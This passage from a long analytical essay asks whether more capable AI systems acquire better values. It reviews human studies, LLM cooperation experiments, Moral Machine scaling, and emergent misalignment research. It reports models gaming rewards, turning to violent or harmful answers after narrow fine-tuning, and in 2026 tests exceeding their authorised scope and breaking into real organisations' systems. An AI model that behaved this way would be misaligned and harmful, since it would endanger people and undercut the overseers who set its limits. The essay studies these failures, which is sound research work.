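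Finally, Dung appeals to how developers build current systems. Reinforcement learning can make a system skilful at earning almost any reward, unless the reward is too rare for the system to learn from. Programs trained to play video games often find ways to collect points without playing as their designers intended, and some have gone round in circles indefinitely. They pursued something pointless with great skill, a combination that defenders of the argument from human reasoning consider unlikely.

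These programs had narrow abilities, however. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world problems from just any reward. Perhaps only rich and varied rewards can produce general ability, and those might limit which goals a capable system ends up with. A system can also learn to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. If a game always places a coin at the right-hand edge of the screen, a program that learns to seek coins and one that learns to move right will earn the same reward until someone moves the coin. This makes goals harder to predict from training, but it gives no reason to expect the unintended goals to be better.

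### People who change their aims

People are a counterexample to the claim that agents keep their final goals. A man who cares mostly about his career may have a daughter and come to care far more about her, without having reasoned that loving her would help his career.

Dung offers two replies. One is to treat basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as people's final goals, on the grounds that nobody gives them up. But hunger strikers have starved to death for political causes. This definition would preserve the comparison between people and machines, but it would also exclude most of what people care about. It implies, for example, that love for one's child is not a final goal, which is hard to believe.

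His other reply is that people and machines may differ. Reasoning may help shape what people want, while training by reward sets a machine's goals without involving its reasoning. This reply is more plausible, but in making it he concedes that intelligence and goals may be linked in humans. It also makes human examples poor evidence for either side, whether they are abolitionists cited to show that a superintelligence would be good or educated Nazis cited to show that it would be bad.

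People sometimes protect their present aims in the way Dung describes. A recovering alcoholic may take a longer route home to avoid a bar, because he knows that passing it may change what he wants. But people often let their aims change, or even hope they will, as when someone takes up religious practice because she wants to believe.

Häggström thinks this flexibility comes from confusion rather than superior intelligence. People don't know exactly what they want, so they try one aim after another until something feels right. A machine with perfect insight into its own goal would have no reason to do this. His explanation doesn't require the machine to be stupid, but it does assume that the machine has an exact goal to find. If its goals were as unclear as ours, better insight would only show it that they were unclear.

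### Minds without one fixed goal

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that protecting ecosystems is worthier than making paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then do that". He is right, but this makes the stability of the paperclip maximiser's goal partly a matter of definition. It leaves open whether the machines people build will keep their goals, as the pure maximiser does, or give them up when they find something worthier.

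Aaronson thinks powerful AI may have partial or malleable goals, or goals that look different depending on how one describes the system. One could say that ChatGPT aims to be friendly and helpful, to predict the next word accurately, both, or neither. He adds that a superintelligence whose goals included pursuing and applying wisdom would not kill people to make paperclips. Dung also accepts that a system's final goal would be harder to identify if it learned in some way other than by reward.

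Having several goals doesn't by itself make a mind open to moral argument. Suppose a system values honesty, helping its users and finishing its tasks. If it has a fixed rule for trading these off, the rule amounts to one complicated goal, and the system has the same reason to protect it as the paperclip maximiser has to protect its own. If the trade-offs are unsettled, the system has more room to reflect. Müller and Cannon note that people often reconsider their goals when two conflict and they have to decide which is more important.

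An AI system that noticed a conflict between its values could decide that honesty rules out flattering users to please them. It could also decide that finishing tasks justifies a few lies, just as people sometimes resolve an inconsistency by caring about fewer others. The result would depend on how strongly the system held each value at the start and on who argued with it.

Railton recommends building machines that are somewhat uncertain about their goals, so that they look out for signs of harm and can suspend a goal or seek advice. This might make them safer, but Railton is proposing a design, not predicting how intelligent machines would behave without it. The uncertainty also has a drawback, since, as Häggström points out, people who are unsure what they want are easy to influence. A machine that good arguments could improve might also be corrupted by clever bad ones.

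### Far beyond the human range

Even if intelligence and moral concern are linked in people, the link cannot show what would happen in a mind far more intelligent than any person. Take again a correlation of 0.2 between two normally distributed traits. A person z standard deviations above average in intelligence will on average be 0.2z above average in moral concern. Individuals vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²), or about 0.98. The probability that such a person has more moral concern than the average human is therefore

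Φ(0.2z/0.98),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. For z = 2 this gives 66%, as before. If the formula still held at z = 10, it would give 98%.

That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the relationship stays linear. The table shows how the result at z = 10 would change if the relationship were different above z = 2, a level that only about one person in 44 exceeds.

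| The link beyond two standard deviations | Chance of above-average moral concern at ten |
|---|---|
| Continues unchanged | 98% |
| Levels off | 66% |
| Reverses at the same rate | 11% |

Studies of people could hardly tell these possibilities apart, because the three differ for only one person in 44. A normal distribution would put about one person in 3.5 million more than five standard deviations above the mean, and nobody ten above it. Intelligence tests also rank people against each other, so it isn't clear what a score of ten standard deviations would mean. A machine with more moral concern than the average person could still be dangerous if it had far more power than any person.

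The link could realistically be different for artificial minds, because some of the reasons intelligent people behave well depend on their limits. Even the cleverest person can't ignore the police, and needs other people to grow his food. A mind that could safely do without everyone else would lose those reasons, just as Proto's higher-scoring players mostly stopped cooperating when the games became shorter.

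Machines would also differ from people in kind. People with larger brains tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests, with a correlation of about the same modest size. A sperm whale's brain is more than five times as heavy as a human's, but that is not a reason to expect whales to be good at mathematics. The human correlation comes from comparing brains built to nearly the same plan, so it is weak evidence about brains built differently. Studies of intelligence and values are similarly weak evidence about machines, because they compare people who nearly all had a human childhood and some capacity for sympathy.

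Aaronson anticipated part of this objection. He imagined Yudkowsky replying that the gap between a school bully and Évariste Galois, who made major discoveries in algebra by the age of 20, is microscopic compared with the gap between Galois and a superintelligence. But if weak correlations in humans can't show that a superintelligence would be good, they also can't show that its intelligence and values would be only weakly linked.

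### Values, or knowledge of values?

Learning from people doesn't solve the problem of a language model being a different kind of mind, because learning to predict text gives it knowledge of many values without making any of them its own. Human writing contains every sort of character, so a model has to capture a hospice nurse's kindness to predict how her letter will continue and a torturer's cruelty to predict his memoir.

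In Railton's example, a machine that feels no nostalgia could still recognize that the French line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" calls for a wistful "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than a flat question about previous years. A translation needs only the right words. In ethics, too, a machine may not need to feel anything when it helps someone, but other people's interests must count for their own sake in its decisions. A machine without that concern might act just as well as one with it until helping required a sacrifice or nobody was checking.

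Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, accept that more capable current language models tend to match people's moral judgements better. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, not to intelligence itself. They also argue that rewarding a model for answers people like makes it comply with human preferences without making it care about human welfare.

The first point matters a great deal for premise 3, because if developers put more safety training into their more capable models, capability and good behaviour will rise together even if neither affects the other. The second point is less certain. Parents also praise children for sharing and scold them for hitting, and many children come to care about the people they first treated well to please an adult. Training a model with rewards therefore doesn't prove that it merely complies. But a model may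 not develop as a child does, because the child probably already had some sympathy for others that praise could build on.

The human pattern has the best chance of carrying over if training brings out one of the better characters in human writing and makes it stable. A model that acquired a conscientious person's outlook might also acquire the habit of changing its mind when someone points out an inconsistency. The pattern would then carry over because the model had started from a human outlook. If training brought out a worse character, the same ability to reason could help the model find excuses, as it helped many defenders of slavery.

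### Why people expect clever machines to be good

Myers and Everett tested whether people infer an AI's morality from its intelligence. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and specified their main analyses in advance. The five main studies asked British adults to read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and some studies included both, with different groups reading about each. Some participants read that the agent was very intelligent or unintelligent. Others read that a breakthrough, for example a pill for Tom or an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI, had suddenly made the agent far more intelligent.

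On average, people expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral. They might have meant only that it would understand morality better, so the researchers separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence included knowing moral norms and predicting whether an act would turn out well. Motivation included wanting to help others and avoid harm. The researchers also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals were.

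In one of these studies, 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after the breakthrough. The table gives the average changes on scales from 1 to 7, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The rise in moral motivation is the important result, because getting better at achieving goals is no obvious reason to have kinder ones. People also inferred kinder goals from greater ability more strongly for OmegaAI than for Tom, even though humans' history of living together might link the two traits. OmegaAI's larger gain in trust is less surprising than it looks, because people had trusted it much less than Tom at the start and the breakthrough brought it roughly level with him. The small rise in trust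 for Tom could be due to chance.

In the last study, researchers asked 365 people directly what the breakthrough would change. Participants expected it to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. It is reasonable to expect both, since a more capable machine could do more harm if it turned out to have bad goals. Results for danger varied across the other studies.

Some of the inference may also be reasonable. The stories gave people little information besides the agent's intelligence, so even a weak belief that intelligent people are kinder would raise their ratings. Some people may have assumed that the developers would make a powerful AI behave well, though the stories mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence. Short stories about an imaginary AI may be a poor guide to how people treat real systems, and people in other countries may think differently.

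The experiments are evidence about people's expectations, not about machines. They do suggest that premise 3 shouldn't be trusted just because it seems natural, since people would probably find it natural whether or not it was true. Myers and Everett warn that if current models behave well because developers worked to make them do so, a public that credits the models' intelligence instead may see less need for that work.

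## Do more capable language models behave better?

More capable language models tend to match people's moral judgements more closely, but they don't reliably cooperate more. In two sets of experiments from 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, mostly cooperated less than ordinary models. Newer models differ greatly in how much they cooperate, and which company trained a model is a better predictor of this than the model's size or ability to reason. Even a strong link between capability and good conduct would be hard to interpret, because developers train models to behave well.

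### How a model gets its dispositions

A language model learns to play many characters from human writing. Developers then reward the answers that people prefer, which makes one character, usually a polite and helpful assistant, much more likely than the others. This stage includes safety training, which rewards a model for refusing to help with a crime, for example. Developers also reward reasoning models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems.

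Developers have the most reason to worry about their most capable models, so they give those models more safety training. Suppose a company's small model refuses 60% of harmful requests after training on 1,000 safety examples, and its large model refuses 90% after training on 10,000. The large model may behave better because it is more capable, because it was trained on ten times as many examples, or because it learned more from each one.

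Training can also make capable models look worse. If a model learns from practice on mathematics to treat every question as a search for the highest score, it may play a cooperation game selfishly. The selfishness would then come from its training rather than from reasoning itself.

### Reasoning models in economic games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from work by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who claimed that reflection makes people more selfish. That claim has mostly failed to replicate, but Li and Shirado found a similar effect in language models.

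The researchers first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, play a one-shot public goods game with four players. It could contribute all of its 100 points or none, and it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in about a third of trials. Telling it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut its contributions by more than half.

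Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four companies, running each game 100 times. In one of the games, the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a stranger. Each cell lists the ordinary model's figure first and the reasoning model's second.

| Models | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Average gift in dictator game |
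|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41, 32 |

The reasoning model was less generous in every comparison. In the OpenAI pair, o1 was also less willing to give up points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. Li and Shirado then ran ten-round public goods games with different mixes of GPT-4o and o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Proto's stronger human reasoners, by contrast, kept profitable cooperation going. However, they knew how likely another round was, while the models were told only that future interactions were uncertain.

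Three of the four pairs consist of separate models, whose training may have differed in ways unrelated to reasoning. The fourth is a cleaner test because it compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. With thinking on, the model's cooperation hardly fell, though it gave away less in the dictator game. The first experiment also used a single model, and its cooperation fell substantially. But asking a model to reflect and answer again may hint that its first answer was wrong.

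Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a chance to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. It also chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other and a group without this option. Each copy received another 20 tokens for rewards and punishments. If it spent none of these, it earned 52 tokens in a round when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

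| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

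People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. They mainly used punishment to get each other to cooperate, whereas the models used rewards more.

The title "Corrupted by Reasoning" fits o1-mini better than o3-mini. o3-mini contributed more on average as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, though they did only one run at high effort, so that result is weak evidence. o1-mini's selfish reasoning didn't even give it a good score, since it earned roughly what players get when nobody contributes.

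The two teams offered different explanations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues looked at the reasons the models gave. Models whose cooperation grew were 63 percentage points more likely to give cooperative arguments than models whose cooperation collapsed. For example, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But Llama, the most generous model, also wrote that contributing would increase its payoff, so the stated reasons don't clearly separate kindness from strategy.

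Li and Shirado suggested that ordinary models are generous because people rewarded them for being considerate. They traced the selfishness of reasoning models to techniques that researchers first developed to beat experts at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This explanation is speculative. A simpler possibility is that reasoning models learn to look for the correct answer, and in game theory textbooks the correct move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

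### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all these models, and tests of their successors don't show a general trend towards selfishness. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

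The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's cheaper models cooperated about 40% of the time and its more capable ones about 70%. If capability strongly affected cooperation, every company's models should have shown the same trend. Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation than a model's size, generation or ability to reason.

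The models were much more alike in skills such as coordinating with a partner. Models with similar strategic ability thus differed greatly in their willingness to cooperate, as one would expect from practical orthogonality.

Some of the cooperation was clearly strategic. The models knew the game would end after ten rounds, so nobody could punish a defection in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar games. Affonso thought Claude might be treating cooperation as an end in itself, but accepted that it might not have applied the reasoning that leads to defecting in the last round.

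de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared two generations of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 20 rounds against a scripted partner, who was either generous or exploitative. The newer reasoning models based their choices mostly on the partner's strategy and reputation, and paid less consistent attention to pictures of the partner's facial expressions. Again, some kept cooperating to the end and others reliably defected in the last round. As de Melo and colleagues acknowledged, the two generations also differed in size, training data, human feedback and safety tuning, so reasoning may not be what changed their behaviour.

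### Values, or a reading of the task?

People who give away money in an experiment go home with less, but a language model loses nothing it can use when it gives away points. Li and Shirado's instructions also didn't say whether the model should try to earn many points, so its choices may reflect how it interpreted the question rather than how selfish it is. Similarly, a kind person will write "defect" when the prisoner's dilemma comes up in an economics exam, and a selfish person may say "cooperate" in a job interview.

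Gemini 2.0 Flash shows how much a model's interpretation of the question can matter. It cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but its cooperation rate didn't exceed 18.5% in any round of Affonso's repeated games. Its opponents' behaviour can't explain the difference, because the rate was already low in the first round, before they had acted. Self-interest can't explain it either, since a selfish player has more reason to cooperate in a repeated game. The two studies used different payoffs and wording, and one or both must have changed how the model interpreted the question.

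Seemingly trivial details can have equally large effects. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout in several dilemmas, varying how many past rounds it could see. In one dilemma, without written reasoning, the model cooperated 100% of the time with no history, almost never with one or two rounds, 99% of the time with three, and never with five. It is hard to see how concern for other players could produce this pattern.

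De Melo and colleagues also tested a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does, so selfless and selfish players alike should always cooperate. The older models often didn't cooperate, so they hadn't fully understood the payoffs, and their choices in the prisoner's dilemma are a poor guide to their values. The newer models cooperated almost every time.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models how similar the other player was to them. Some models switched to full cooperation once the similarity score passed a point between 60% and 80%. Either loyalty or self-interest could explain this. Two players who are certain to make the same choice will either both cooperate or both defect, and each earns more if both cooperate. Gemini, Grok and a Qwen model also cooperated when the researchers said that a score existed but was unavailable,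 which neither explanation predicts very well.

A model that misreads a contract negotiation as a puzzle to win will still treat the other side badly, whatever its deeper values, if it has any. Someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know how it behaves across many realistic situations. But the argument from human reasoning is about values that would last as a mind became more capable, and a change of wording can hardly reverse such values.

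### Agreement with people's moral judgements

Studies of moral judgement support the argument more strongly. Kazuhiro Takemoto and his colleagues used the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about driverless cars in unavoidable accidents. Respondents choose whom the car should spare, and the cases vary in nine ways, including the characters' number, age, fitness and social status. The researchers give each feature a score for how much it changes the probability that a character is spared. People's score for social status is about 0.3, for example, which means they are about 30 percentage points more likely to spare a high-status character than a low-status one.

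A model answers thousands of such cases and gets nine scores of its own, m₁ to m₉. Its distance from the average human scores, h₁ to h₉, is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models. Among those with published sizes, larger models were closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. But newer versions weren't always closer. The smaller Llama 3 model had a distance of 0.8, and its update, Llama 3.1, had 1.6.

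*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended this to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The distance between the models' judgments and people's was roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large was therefore about 21% closer to people's judgments, since 10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large (2^10).

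Reasoning models also gave more human-like answers about accidents, and the difference was larger among small models. Takemoto's estimates imply that reasoning reduced the distance from human answers by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9% for one with 100 billion. In games, however, many reasoning models had cooperated less.

Takemoto tried to account for improvements in training by including each model's release date, but this didn't change the result. Safety training could still be the explanation, because a company can give a large model more of it than a small one released on the same day. Nearly all the models were also released within two years of each other, and most had some training as assistants.

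Agreeing with people isn't the same as having good values, as the Moral Machine itself illustrates. Its respondents preferred to save fit people over unfit people and those of high status over those of low status. Imagine a model that matches them exactly on the other seven features but gives no weight to fitness or status. Using the human scores of about 0.2 and 0.3, its distance is

√(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36,

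which is more than half the distance of the closest GPT-4 model (0.6). Yet many people would consider its answers better than the human average. Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of personal characteristics.

These scores also measure only moral judgement. A model gives up nothing by choosing whom a car should spare, so the results don't show what it would do if acting well conflicted with finishing its task.

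### Narrow training, broad effects

If capability kept a model's values good, it should be hard to corrupt those values without also damaging its abilities. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a little training could make a model behave badly across many subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of computer code with security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

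Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the control conditions, fine-tuning on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational, had no such effect. Apparently, the flaws themselves mattered less than what they implied about someone who slips them into code without warning. One theory is that the training strengthens a malicious character that the model had already learned from human writing.

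How often this happens is unclear. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team got its best-known result, misaligned answers about 20% of the time, on eight questions it had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 other models showed it in both of their training runs.

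Researchers asked models to finish sentences, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. A large DeepSeek model wrote that it would end the friendship after being trained on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after being trained on insecure code. This effect was stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67) and appeared consistently only in those with more than 200 billion parameters. In most affected cases, the effect appeared after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task, so stopping the training earlier would have prevented it.

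Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training. To check whether the models had simply become less competent, they also tested them on science, arithmetic and following instructions. Six of the eight stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original performance on these tests, including Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviour deteriorated the second most. Larger models were not clearly more affected in this study, and the newest two were affected least.

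This counts against Railton's suggestion that developers couldn't remove a system's moral ability without damaging the rest of its intelligence. All eight models did show some damage, in that they gave fewer coherent answers. But if the two abilities had a common source, one would expect the loss of coherence to closely follow the loss of good behaviour, and it didn't. The models may also have kept their knowledge of what is right but stopped acting on it.

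Other researchers doubt that the training teaches a model to be bad. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned a model on harmless aesthetic preferences and rated 54 of its 918 coherent answers, or about 6%, as misaligned. Another team had reported a rate of about 4% after training on harmful code. Perhaps almost any further training can weaken safety training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that both the harm and its repair depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

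Either explanation is a problem for the argument from human reasoning. If models learn a bad character from a few thousand examples, their intelligence doesn't make them resist it. If their safety training merely wears off, then that training, not their intelligence, had kept them well behaved. But broad effects could help developers if training a model to act well in a few areas made it act well in others.

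### What developers reported in 2026

Developers' tests show that highly capable models still sometimes exceed the limits set for them. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

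In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency. If the models mistook the real systems for practice targets, they may not have been willing to harm anyone. The question of whether a model's behaviour reflects its values or its reading of the situation therefore also arises in settings with more serious consequences than economic games.

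The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June considers what people could do with Mythos 5 without safeguards. It concludes that the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic evidently does not rely on the model's intelligence to stop it from helping such people.

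These reports don't show that capability makes models worse. More capable models have more opportunities to do harm, and developers test them harder. Suppose that an old model and a new one both try to get around a restriction in 5% of tasks, but the old one succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the new one in 80%. Breaches would rise from 1% of tasks to 4% even though the models' dispositions were the same. A model can also exceed its authority while trying to help, so disobedience doesn't necessarily indicate bad values.

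### Separating capability from safety training

A better experiment would vary capability and training independently. Researchers would train models of several sizes on the same text, after removing descriptions of how AI assistants ought to behave. They would teach every model to follow instructions, using neutral tasks such as summarising articles. Then they would make three copies of each model: one with no moral training, one trained on examples of good conduct, and one trained on examples of bad conduct. The group trained on bad conduct would have to stay small and isolated.

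Next, they would put each copy in situations where acting well requires a sacrifice, such as failing a task to avoid deceiving a customer, and where nothing suggests that the model is being tested. Suppose the small models act well 50% of the time with no moral training, 70% after good examples and 30% after bad ones. The table gives invented results for the large models under three hypotheses.

| Training | Small model | Large model, if capability improves values | Large model, if only training matters | Large model, if capability amplifies training |
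|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Good examples | 70% | 85% | 70% | 90% |
| Bad examples | 30% | 45% | 30% | 10% |

The large model behaves better in the second row under both the first and third hypotheses, so that row alone can't distinguish them. Nearly all evidence about commercial models comes from that row. The third row separates the two hypotheses, because a model whose reasoning improves its values should partly overcome a bad education.

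Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different amounts of moral training, because large models may learn more from each example. They would also need several training runs for each condition, since Schreiber and Goldstein sometimes got different results from two runs of the same model. To test reasoning separately from size, they could vary how long the same trained copy reasons before it acts.

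Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Domingues and colleagues compared most of their harmful datasets with versions that had the same questions but good answers, and the versions with good answers caused almost no misconduct. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code did more damage to larger models, as the third hypothesis predicts for the bottom row. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and both teams mostly used models that companies had already trained to behave well. Schreiber and Goldstein did test one very large DeepSeek model before and after its training as an assistant. On a ten-point scale of good conduct, insecure code lowered the earlier version's score by about 1.8 points more than secure code did, and the later version's by about 3.7 points more. The later version's score may have fallen further because that version behaved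 better to begin with.
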